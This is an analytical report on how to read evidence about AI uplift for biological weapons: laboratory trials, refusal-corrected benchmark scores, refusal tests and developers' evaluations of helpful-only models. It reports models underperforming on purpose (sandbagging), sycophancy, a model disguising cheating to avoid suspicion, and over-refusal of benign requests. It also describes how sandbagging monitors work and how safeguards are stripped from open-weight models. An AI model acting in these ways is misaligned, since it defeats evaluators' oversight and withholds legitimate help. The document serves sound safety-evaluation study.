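The most important objection to relying on the trial today is that its models are old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. If wrong advice caused much of the trouble with cloning, newer models might help considerably more. Better advice doesn't guarantee more successes, since people still have to carry it out. But models helped most clearly with cell culture, which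 depends heavily on manual skill.

For reasons like these, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". They also didn't test specialised biology tools or automated laboratory equipment, either of which might make a model more useful.

The design also made some things easier than they would be in reality. The researchers provided the laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning, and let participants do each task separately without combining the results. A novice who completed all three core tasks would still have been some way from building a virus independently. This limits what we can infer about real attacks from any group's success rate.

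### A pilot with ten people

Another, smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never done this kind of work. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model, with a "deep research" mode for longer investigations. All ten had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein related to insulin, and could try again if they failed.

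OpenAI provided the access, but the researchers don't describe the model's safeguards. The configuration closest to the one they tested is the deployed product, with classifiers marked as unknown. The missing information matters less than it would in a study of attack planning, because a model is unlikely to refuse help with such a common and harmless procedure.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in o1's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, the gap had narrowed to one person, with four people with o1 and three without it having completed all three days. Laboratory tests found the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without it.

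| | People with o1 | People with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with no uplift. Experts helped volunteers who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do alone. The researchers argue that the value of such a small study lies in watching how people use the model. In earlier trial runs with a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, people repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

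The two laboratory studies had opposite problems. The Los Alamos task was easy enough that most people could complete it with some expert help and no model, which left little room for a model to improve results. Active Site's core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished it.

### Repeating the trial with 2026 models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the larger trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it is committed to running more. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

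A repeat trial of the same size might be too small to detect an improvement. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% in 2030. If 6.6% still succeeded with the internet alone, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the difference between 6.6% and 11%. A much larger increase would be easier to detect, and it is more plausible than those forecasts suggest because newer models give better advice.

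In the METR post, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. His plan assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

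## Correcting biology test scores for refused questions

Human trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence about the newest models comes from tests that a model answers alone. Safeguards complicate the scores on these tests too, because many models refuse some of the questions.

### How a refusal enters a score

Let r be the share of questions a model refuses and a its accuracy on the questions it answers. Testers usually report one of two scores:

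- with refusals counted as wrong: (1 − r) × a
- with refusals left out: a

The second is the refusal-corrected score. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right. Then its refusal rate r is 0.2 and its accuracy on the questions it answers, a, is 0.6, so the model scores 48% if refusals count as wrong and 60% if they don't count at all.

Neither figure is necessarily what the model would have scored if it had answered everything. If u is the accuracy it would have had on the refused questions, its full score would be (1 − r)a + ru. We don't know u, but it has to be between 0 and 1, so the full score must lie between these bounds:

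- lower bound: (1 − r)a
- upper bound: (1 − r)a + r

In the example, the bounds are 48% and 68%. The gap between them is always r, so refusing 5% of a test leaves 5 percentage points of uncertainty, and refusing half of it leaves 50.

The refusal-corrected score equals the full score only if u = a, meaning the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. It might have done worse, because the most sensitive questions are often about specialised work that few people have written about. It might also have done better, because a model can refuse an easy question that names a notorious pathogen. In the example, the refusal-corrected score is 60%, but the full score would be 53% if the model would have got 5 of the 20 refused questions right, and 66% if it would have got 18 right.

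The bounds account only for outright refusals. A model trained to give partial answers may give a vague reply that earns no marks, which lowers a and leaves r unchanged. Its real ability could then be above the upper bound.

Testers can reduce the uncertainty from refusals by comparing two models on only the questions that both answered, although this leaves out the most sensitive part of the test. They can also run each question several times, since a model that refuses a question in some runs may answer it in others. The best solution is to test a helpful-only version of the same model, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes for a later OpenAI model.

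### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing two pre-release snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that filter biological content, but the model could still refuse questions. SecureBio gave the later snapshot four sets of questions.

| Test | What it asks about | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in laboratory work with viruses | 52.0% | None |
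| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Advanced problems that only a handful of experts could solve | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The Virology Capabilities Test is the oldest of these, and SecureBio modelled the molecular biology and human pathogen tests on it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322, of which 221 include an image. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored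 43.8% on the whole test.

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two World Class Biology questions. The tests measure only written advice, though, and the virology test leaves out the most hazardous material, which probably helps explain why GPT-5.5 refused none of its questions.

Scores on tests with the same name aren't always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a Virology Capabilities Test score of 52% for Beam, the open-weight model from the small planning trial, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%. But Beam answered only the 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the test, while GPT-5.5's score is for the full original set, including images. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which the published results for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from an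 early variant with slightly different questions.

#### A ten-point lead that may be a tie

World Class Biology has 96 written-answer questions, which SecureBio marks against a rubric. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Three older OpenAI models scored higher after correction for refusals, with GPT-5.2 Pro the highest at 63.2%, but each had refused about 16% of the questions.

Counting those refusals as wrong gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 0.84 × 63.2%, or about 53.1%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's. Whether this comparison is fair depends on how SecureBio treated GPT-5.5's refusals, which it doesn't state outright. The table shows both possibilities.

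| Model | Refused | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as wrong | Bounds on full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | About 16% | 63.2% | 53.1% | 53.1% to 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 16% | 57.2% | 48.0% | 48.0% to 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 16% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% to 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, if 53.2% counts refusals as wrong | 4.9% | 55.9% | 53.2% | 53.2% to 58.1% |
| GPT-5.5, if 53.2% leaves refusals out | 4.9% | 53.2% | 50.6% | 50.6% to 55.5% |

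The published ranking suggests that the 53.2% score treats refusals as wrong answers. SecureBio calls it the second-highest score of any frontier model it has tested. That ranking can't be corrected for refusals, because three models would then be ahead. If refusals count as wrong, only GPT-5.2 Pro is close enough to be in first place, since the imprecision of "about 16%" could easily account for a difference of a tenth of a point.

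On that reading, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 are tied when refusals count as wrong, and GPT-5.2 Pro leads by about 7 points when they don't. The apparent 10-point gap between 63.2% and 53.2% comes from mixing the two methods.

Within these bounds, GPT-5.5 could be ahead by up to 5 points, or GPT-5.2 Pro by up to 16. GPT-5.2 Pro is probably at least as good, because GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead only if GPT-5.2 Pro would have failed nearly all the questions it refused. GPT-5.2 Pro's score is also less precise, with a published margin of ±3.8 points compared with ±0.6 for GPT-5.5. And we don't know whether the older models' filters were on. If they were, a filter may have blocked some of the questions in the 16% before the model could answer.

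Even a small refusal rate can change a ranking when scores are close. Beam also refused 4.9% of the questions in World Class Biology. Excluding those questions raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and moved it from eighth to sixth among 13 open-weight models. On the other three tests, Beam's developers counted refusals as wrong without recording the number, so readers can't correct those scores.

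#### A score from a tenth of the test

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5's 64.7%, but it refused over 90% of the questions. Its score would be at most 10% if refusals were counted as wrong, and at least 96% if they were counted as right. The result is therefore compatible with almost any level of ability, and the questions Opus 4 answered were probably not representative of the test.

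GPT-5.4, a less extreme case, also had a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5 and refused 35% of the questions. SecureBio's summary doesn't give the exact score, but if it was 66%, the bounds would be 43% and 78%, so GPT-5.4 could be much worse than GPT-5.5 at this work or considerably better.

Opus 4 also refused more than half of the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine methods. Refused questions aren't always dangerous, so we can't assume that a refusal-corrected score reflects a model's ability even on harmless questions.

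### Refusals that contain part of the answer

So far, the formulas have treated a refusal as an empty answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5's refusals often contained something useful.

This was clearest in tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools to complete a task in several steps. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at one sensitive design task, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. In a set of protein design tasks, it sometimes declined the request, offered a safer alternative, and then did work that met many of the original requirements. In one planning task, it said in every run that it was refusing, but still earned marks.

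If refusals earned nothing, a model's overall score could never exceed 1 − r, the share of attempts it didn't refuse. On several of the protein design tasks, GPT-5.5's score did exceed it. The formula therefore needs another term. If p is the average mark for an attempt that includes a refusal, the overall score is:

(1 − r)a + rp

Counting every refusal as zero removes the rp term and makes the model look less helpful than it was. The refusal-corrected score also ignores marks earned on refused attempts, because it leaves those attempts out. Neither score measures how much help the safeguards withheld. To measure that, someone has to read what the model wrote after declining and compare it with what it could have written.

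SecureBio's experts saw something similar in about 22 hours of open-ended conversation with the two snapshots. The models usually gave general concepts and left out practical detail, but some of their safer replies still contained dual-use information. SecureBio thinks leaving out the detail probably limits the models' help to novices more than to experienced people, who can do more with a general direction.

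Testers also disagree about what a refusal is. On World Class Biology, Beam's developers counted only explicit statements of unwillingness as refusals, so a reply that left out the important part without saying so would count as a wrong answer. On BioTIER, a test of refusals, the same reply would count as a refusal if it offered only general background. Two refusal rates are comparable only if the testers used the same definition.

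### BioTIER and safeguards that change

BioTIER tests whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests and answers harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with PhDs:

- 249 ask for the highest-risk information, which models should refuse to give to almost anyone.
- 149 are about legitimate research that someone could misuse. Models should refuse these for the general public but could answer verified researchers.
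- 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous topics. Models should always answer these.

The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, with no tools and no attempt to bypass the safeguards. They counted a block by the provider's filter as a refusal. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what was requested.

Refusal rates on the 398 dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, but most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to dangerous topics. An overall rate can also hide a serious gap, since most models answered every prompt on one dangerous topic, which the researchers keep anonymous.

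BioTIER doesn't check whether answers are correct or complete, so a high answer rate doesn't show that they were good. Marshall and colleagues describe the results as an upper limit on access to information rather than a measure of uplift.

The results also depend on whether people can choose between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and only ten were consistently refused by every model. Strict safeguards on one product therefore do little to stop someone who can switch to another, as volunteers could in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues.

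#### Open-weight models

Of the open-weight models in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused the largest share of the dangerous prompts, at 47.1%. The finding that open-weight models refuse less than half is already out of date. When Beam's developers ran the same prompts on newer models, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% and Beam refused 64.6%.

In their run, gpt-oss-120B refused 61.3%, about 14 points more than in the original study. Its published weights hadn't changed, so the difference must come from how the two teams ran the model or judged its replies. They used different language models as judges, and in the second run gpt-oss-120B was one of its own judges. A gap of about 10 points between two teams' refusal rates may therefore not reflect any difference in safeguards.

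#### The same product two months later

Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first runs in May, using the same prompts and grading method.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Three of the four models had changed by at least 12 points, and not all in the same direction. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from Google's outer filter, but almost all of its refusals in July did. This suggests that Google had added a filter without necessarily changing the model. The four models' scores on harmless prompts changed by at most about 2 points. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that testers need to measure safeguards repeatedly.

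A product's test result therefore needs a test date as well as a model name. "Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous prompts" described the product fairly well in May but poorly in July. Human studies of products have the same problem, since safeguards could change during an eight-week study. Researchers could check for this by giving the product the same prompts at the beginning, middle and end of the study.

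Correcting a score using a model's accuracy from a test in May and its refusal rate from a test in July may combine two different configurations. Even on the same day, the refusal rate can depend on how testers access the model. In its April tests, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused less often than GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, but it drew no firm conclusion from the difference because GPT-5.4's rate included its safety classifiers and GPT-5.5's didn't.

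### Whether refusal rates reveal anything about ability

The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reported that two papers show refusals in biology "tell you almost nothing". Both papers are about whether refusals are a good sign of safety, not about what models can do.

The larger one, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), uses 47 sets of three protein design requests. Each set repeats the same task with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. *RefusalBench* measures how well each model told the requests apart using Youden's J, which here is the share of dual-use requests a model refuses minus the share of benign ones it refuses. J is 0 for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing.

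Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions because it refused many more benign requests without refusing more dual-use ones. Half of the 18 frontier models tended to hedge on dual-use requests and then help. The company behind the study builds AI tools for biologists, so it has an interest in showing that models refuse too much, but the matched requests make the basic result fairly convincing.

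The other paper, Caleb DeLeeuw's *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), is a weekend project that tested five small models. Their refusals depended heavily on technical settings unrelated to how dangerous the question was. The result is a useful warning about testing methods but weak evidence about frontier models.

Both papers support the claim that a refusal often reflects the provider's policy. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models had the same policy reason code. In a separate test of models using research tools, Wintermute and colleagues (2026) found that most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task. Neither paper shows that refusals are unrelated to ability, because neither was designed to measure whether the models' answers were correct.

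Refusal may even be weakly correlated with ability among closed models, because developers have more reason to restrict the models that worry them most. In the BioTIER study, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the dangerous prompts, while most of Anthropic's larger models from the same period refused over 90%. The correlation doesn't hold for open-weight models. Kimi K3 had the best World Class Biology score of the 13 models that Beam's developers compared, but refused no more than 35.9% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts.

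## Reading developers' tests of models without refusal training

Helpful-only models are versions of a model that don't refuse requests. Their main purpose is to let developers test a model without having to correct its score for refusals. Outsiders rarely get access to them, so most public evidence about them comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests.

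Tests of helpful-only models show a developer how much its safeguards have to prevent. They also give some idea of what people could do if those safeguards failed, or if an open-weight model became as capable.

### From training snapshots to a release

Developers can make a helpful-only version from any snapshot of a model. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version. For each test, it reports the highest score any of them achieved.

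Human trials take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. The people in the trials never used the final model, with or without its safeguards. Anthropic then compared scores on automated tests and concluded that the earlier version's dangerous abilities were similar to the final model's.

That comparison depends on the quality of the automated tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of this kind have quickly become too easy. If two versions both score near the maximum, the test can't show which is more capable. Mythos Preview scored 0.94 on one long virology task but 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the second test is probably more useful for comparing versions.

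Reporting the highest score also adds a small upward bias, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. If four equally capable snapshots take a test on which chance moves scores by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be, on average, about 3 points above their true ability.

Some scores come from more than one version of a model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a Sonnet 4 score for a virology task in which a helpful-only model did the part of the work that the main model had refused.

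### Which version each company tests

Anthropic describes its practice most clearly. It uses both ordinary and helpful-only versions for automated biology tests, and it used helpful-only versions in its two most recent expert trials. For the earlier planning trial with Opus 4, it wrote only that it had removed the safeguards, but it states in the same card that it uses a helpful-only model when one is available, so that trial probably belongs in the helpful-only row too.

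OpenAI's practice has varied. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its refusal training in place but tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers need to check which version of each OpenAI model a test used.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that the company removes safeguards when it tests dual-use abilities. Grok 4's safeguards included safety training, written instructions to refuse and input filters, and xAI doesn't specify which of these it removed. It would have been easy to switch off the instructions and filters, but removing the effects of safety training would have required a different version of the model. The results are safest to read as "classifiers off, refusal training unknown".

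The configuration Google DeepMind tested is best recorded as unknown unless the model's card specifies it. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The list evidently omits older work, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

### Novices planning with Claude Opus 4

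For the planning trial described in its 2025 card, Anthropic hired 8 to 10 people per group through two outside firms. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude, including its extended thinking mode and research tool, but no guidance on how to use them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
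| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every plan contained critical failures, so although Opus 4 helped people write much better plans, the trial doesn't show that it helped anyone write one that would work. Anthropic notes that the Sonnet 4 group used an early snapshot that was probably less capable than the final model.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but close enough that the company couldn't rule out dangerous uplift. It released the model with stronger protections.

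No model could have reached the upper threshold, which was five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gain was 75.

The ratio is also imprecise. Anthropic doesn't explain what its ± figures represent, but Opus 4's ratio would be about 5.3 if the control score were 12% and 1.7 if it were 38%. The gain of 38 points is a better summary and is probably real, because it is about twice its own standard error even if the margins are standard errors.

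### Experts with Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's expert trials used a harder task. Biologists with PhD-level training had to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol unworkable.

| Model | People | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
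| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | Not stated | 9.57 | 0.403 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | 2 | 8.36 | 0.498 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.8 | 0.668 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview working alone | None (5 runs) | | 4.0 | Not stated | Not stated |

The 1.97-fold figure for Opus 4.5 compares average scores, so it doesn't mean nearly twice as many people succeeded. In its November 2025 card for that model, Anthropic says it had chosen two warning thresholds in advance: a ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average. Opus 4.5's ratio was just below the first threshold.

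Dividing 0.668 by 1.97 gives an average control score of about 0.339. If the control group had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have reached the threshold of 2. The group had 11 people, so this would have happened if one of them had scored about 6 points lower out of 100, which is too small a difference to determine anyone's view of the model.

The trend across models is also less certain than it looks in the table. People had twice as long with Opus 4.5 as with Opus 4. Each trial's control group had the same time as the group using the model, so the ratios are fairer to compare than the raw scores. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had a day less or because the groups were small. The later card also gives the Opus 4.5 average as 5.6 rather than 5.8.

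#### Checking the 0.64 and 0.37 figures

Some accounts of the Mythos Preview trial give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, from 33 participants. Neither score appears in the written results in Anthropic's card, so both are best treated as unconfirmed. If they are right, the ratio between them is about 1.7, lower than the ratio for Opus 4.5.

The figure of 33 combines 28 people and 5 runs in which Mythos Preview worked alone. Six of the people had only the internet, 10 had Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview, so the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet involved 18 people. Anthropic describes the improvement as significant, but its size must be quite uncertain because the control group had only six people.

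The card labels the Mythos Preview groups, but not the Opus 4.6 group, as helpful-only. If that group used a version that could refuse, some of the difference between 4.3 and 6.6 failures could come from the safeguards.

No one produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect written protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

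#### A warning threshold that moved

Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, low enough to cross the threshold of 4.5 that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5. By April 2026 the threshold was 1.8, so the result did not count as notable.

The company had warned in the earlier card that its thresholds were very cautious and might change. It also had a reason to set a stricter standard, since the task involves a known virus with a published protocol, and it now uses the trial to assess help with known weapons rather than new ones. The change is defensible, but readers who check only whether each model passed would miss that the newer model did better on the measure and was judged by a different test.

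#### Other evidence in the same card

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time, and no one gave it a 4. In another trial, ten biologists with PhD-level training spent up to 16 hours each planning a catastrophic scenario with the model. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

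These tests all measure written work, but Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, described in its 2025 post on biorisk. Eight people attempted basic procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for a model to help. The post doesn't specify whether that version of Claude could refuse requests.

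### What later cards from 2026 report

Anthropic now judges its models against two thresholds. A model has "CB-1" abilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" abilities if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

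- In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance its most capable models' abilities beyond those of Mythos Preview.
- For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons as limited, but was less sure how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.
- For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported CB-1 abilities but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

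The last finding is the most worrying, but it doesn't apply to Fable 5, the version the public gets. It matters more for stolen weights or a future open-weight equivalent.

Anthropic was still making helpful-only versions later in the year. Its cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 report tests of how well such versions could run online influence campaigns.

According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic already treats several models as having CB-1 abilities, so its tests now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up. The newest results are therefore less relevant to novices, and a model that falls short of CB-2 may still give a novice significant help.

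### Whether a helpful-only result is the ceiling

Anthropic describes its highest automated scores as an estimate of a model's "capabilities ceiling". It would be more cautious to call them the best scores its testers got from the versions they tried. They establish a minimum for what a model can do, because it may be capable of tasks on which it scored poorly.

The 2025 card shows that the helpful-only score is not always the maximum. On one of its virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which had refusal training, scored higher than the helpful-only versions, perhaps because they had improved in other ways during training.

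#### Flaws in helpful-only models

Training a model not to refuse can leave other problems. Research on existing helpful-only models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, has found several:

- **Leftover refusals.** The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. This directly lowers a score.
- **Sycophancy.** Many of the models agreed with users' delusions instead of questioning them. In an uplift trial, a model like this might encourage someone to develop a bad plan.
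- **Poor steerability.** Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when their instructions told them to refuse. This probably matters little in a trial where researchers want the model to help.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** Researchers gave models a goal and information suggesting that doing well at arithmetic would interfere with it. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 then underperformed on purpose much more often than the ordinary version did.

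These weren't biology tests, and the model versions tested may not have been the ones Anthropic used in its trials. Researchers reduced several of the problems by training models to have a consistent helpful-only character, although sycophancy persisted and one form of this training increased deliberate underperformance.

Sycophancy could matter most for the Mythos Preview results. Graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them, and Anthropic cites weak strategic judgement as one reason it thinks the model hasn't reached CB-2. Some of that weakness might come from the helpful-only training rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic could check whether the ordinary version challenges bad ideas more often on harmless research tasks.

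#### Looking for deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for sandbagging, Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Mythos Preview, including 597 from biology tests of the helpful-only version.

Researchers reviewed the 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that scored above their cut-offs for suspicion. They classed one as possible sandbagging, in which the ordinary version found a way to cheat at an AI research task but gave a less impressive cheating answer to avoid looking suspicious. None of the 20 came from the biology tests.

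If the checking model catches every case, finding none in 597 transcripts means the true rate is probably below about 0.5%. But the checking model may well miss some, particularly if the tested model gives a worse answer without revealing why. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on an earlier card, argues that we shouldn't count on a model that hides its abilities to say so in its visible reasoning. The check is therefore more reassuring about obvious refusals than about subtle underperformance.

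#### Limited elicitation

Mythos Preview's results also suggest that its users could have gotten more out of it. Working alone with more tools, the model wrote protocols that scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by people using it. Adding a PhD biologist did not clearly improve the result. People with more practice, more time or better tools might do better than either group.

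Nor is a helpful-only score an upper limit on a modified open-weight model, which someone may also have trained to be better at biology.

#### Reasons a result may overstate risk

A helpful-only result can be below a model's true maximum and still be far above what customers get. When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results, the public had no access to any version of the model, and selected partners could use it only for cybersecurity.

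Anthropic measures uplift against a control group that represents what people could do with tools available in 2023. This makes it easier to compare models over time, but by 2026 people without Claude could use much better tools. The uplift in these trials is therefore probably larger than the marginal risk of a new release.

### What developers choose to publish

Developers choose the tests, set the thresholds, interpret the results and decide what to publish. These choices can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

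Detailed findings could help people who want to make weapons, so developers have good reasons to keep some results private. Anthropic says in its 2025 card that it withholds some sensitive thresholds and results but shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Anthropic describes a week of testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Opus 4.5 card but gives no findings. Readers can't tell whether the missing results would be reassuring.

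Some of the published tests also change from one card to the next. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped tests on which Opus 4.5 had already done too well for them to be useful, and two others it considered outdated or flawed. Each decision is reasonable, but together they make progress harder to follow.

The wording of a threshold can also be open to interpretation. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already provide "significant help" to the groups it covers. Anthropic interprets the threshold as requiring a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and expects to revise the wording.

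We know about these problems largely because Anthropic publishes so much. They don't show that its testing is worse than that of companies that disclose less in their cards. The strongest check on any company's testing is for an outside group to test the same helpful-only version and publish its own results.

### Phrasing a finding

A careful sentence includes the model, the configuration, the people or test, and the result. Most overstatements omit the configuration or treat a written task as a real attack. The result in the last row is invented.

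| Configuration | Correct | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed product | "In RAND's exercise, teams using two 2023 models that could refuse did not write measurably better attack plans." | "Language models can't help people plan biological attacks." |
| Model with classifiers off | "In a 2025 trial, models with their classifiers off did not measurably increase the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks." | "Even with every safeguard removed, AI gives novices no help in the laboratory." |
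| Helpful-only model | "Biologists using a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview wrote protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, and none wrote a complete one." | "Claude's customers can now get working instructions for making a dangerous virus." |
| Open-weight model as released | "In one test, gpt-oss-120B refused 47.1% of dangerous biology prompts." | "People who download gpt-oss-120B can't get help with about half of dangerous requests." |
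| Open-weight model after modification | "After evaluators retrained the model, it answered 50% of the virology questions correctly." | "Anyone who downloads the model has a virologist's skills." |

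## Estimating what an open-weight model can do once it is modified

A test of an open-weight model as released covers only people who use the original version, and they may soon switch to a modified one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that ordinary users don't have to modify a model themselves, because a professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist.

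The developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model after discovering a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it published that August. Casper and colleagues say people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

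Retraining can also reverse techniques meant to make a model forget harmful knowledge, sometimes with fewer than 100 examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do. A level of ability that is acceptable in a closed product may be too high for weights anyone can download.

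### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

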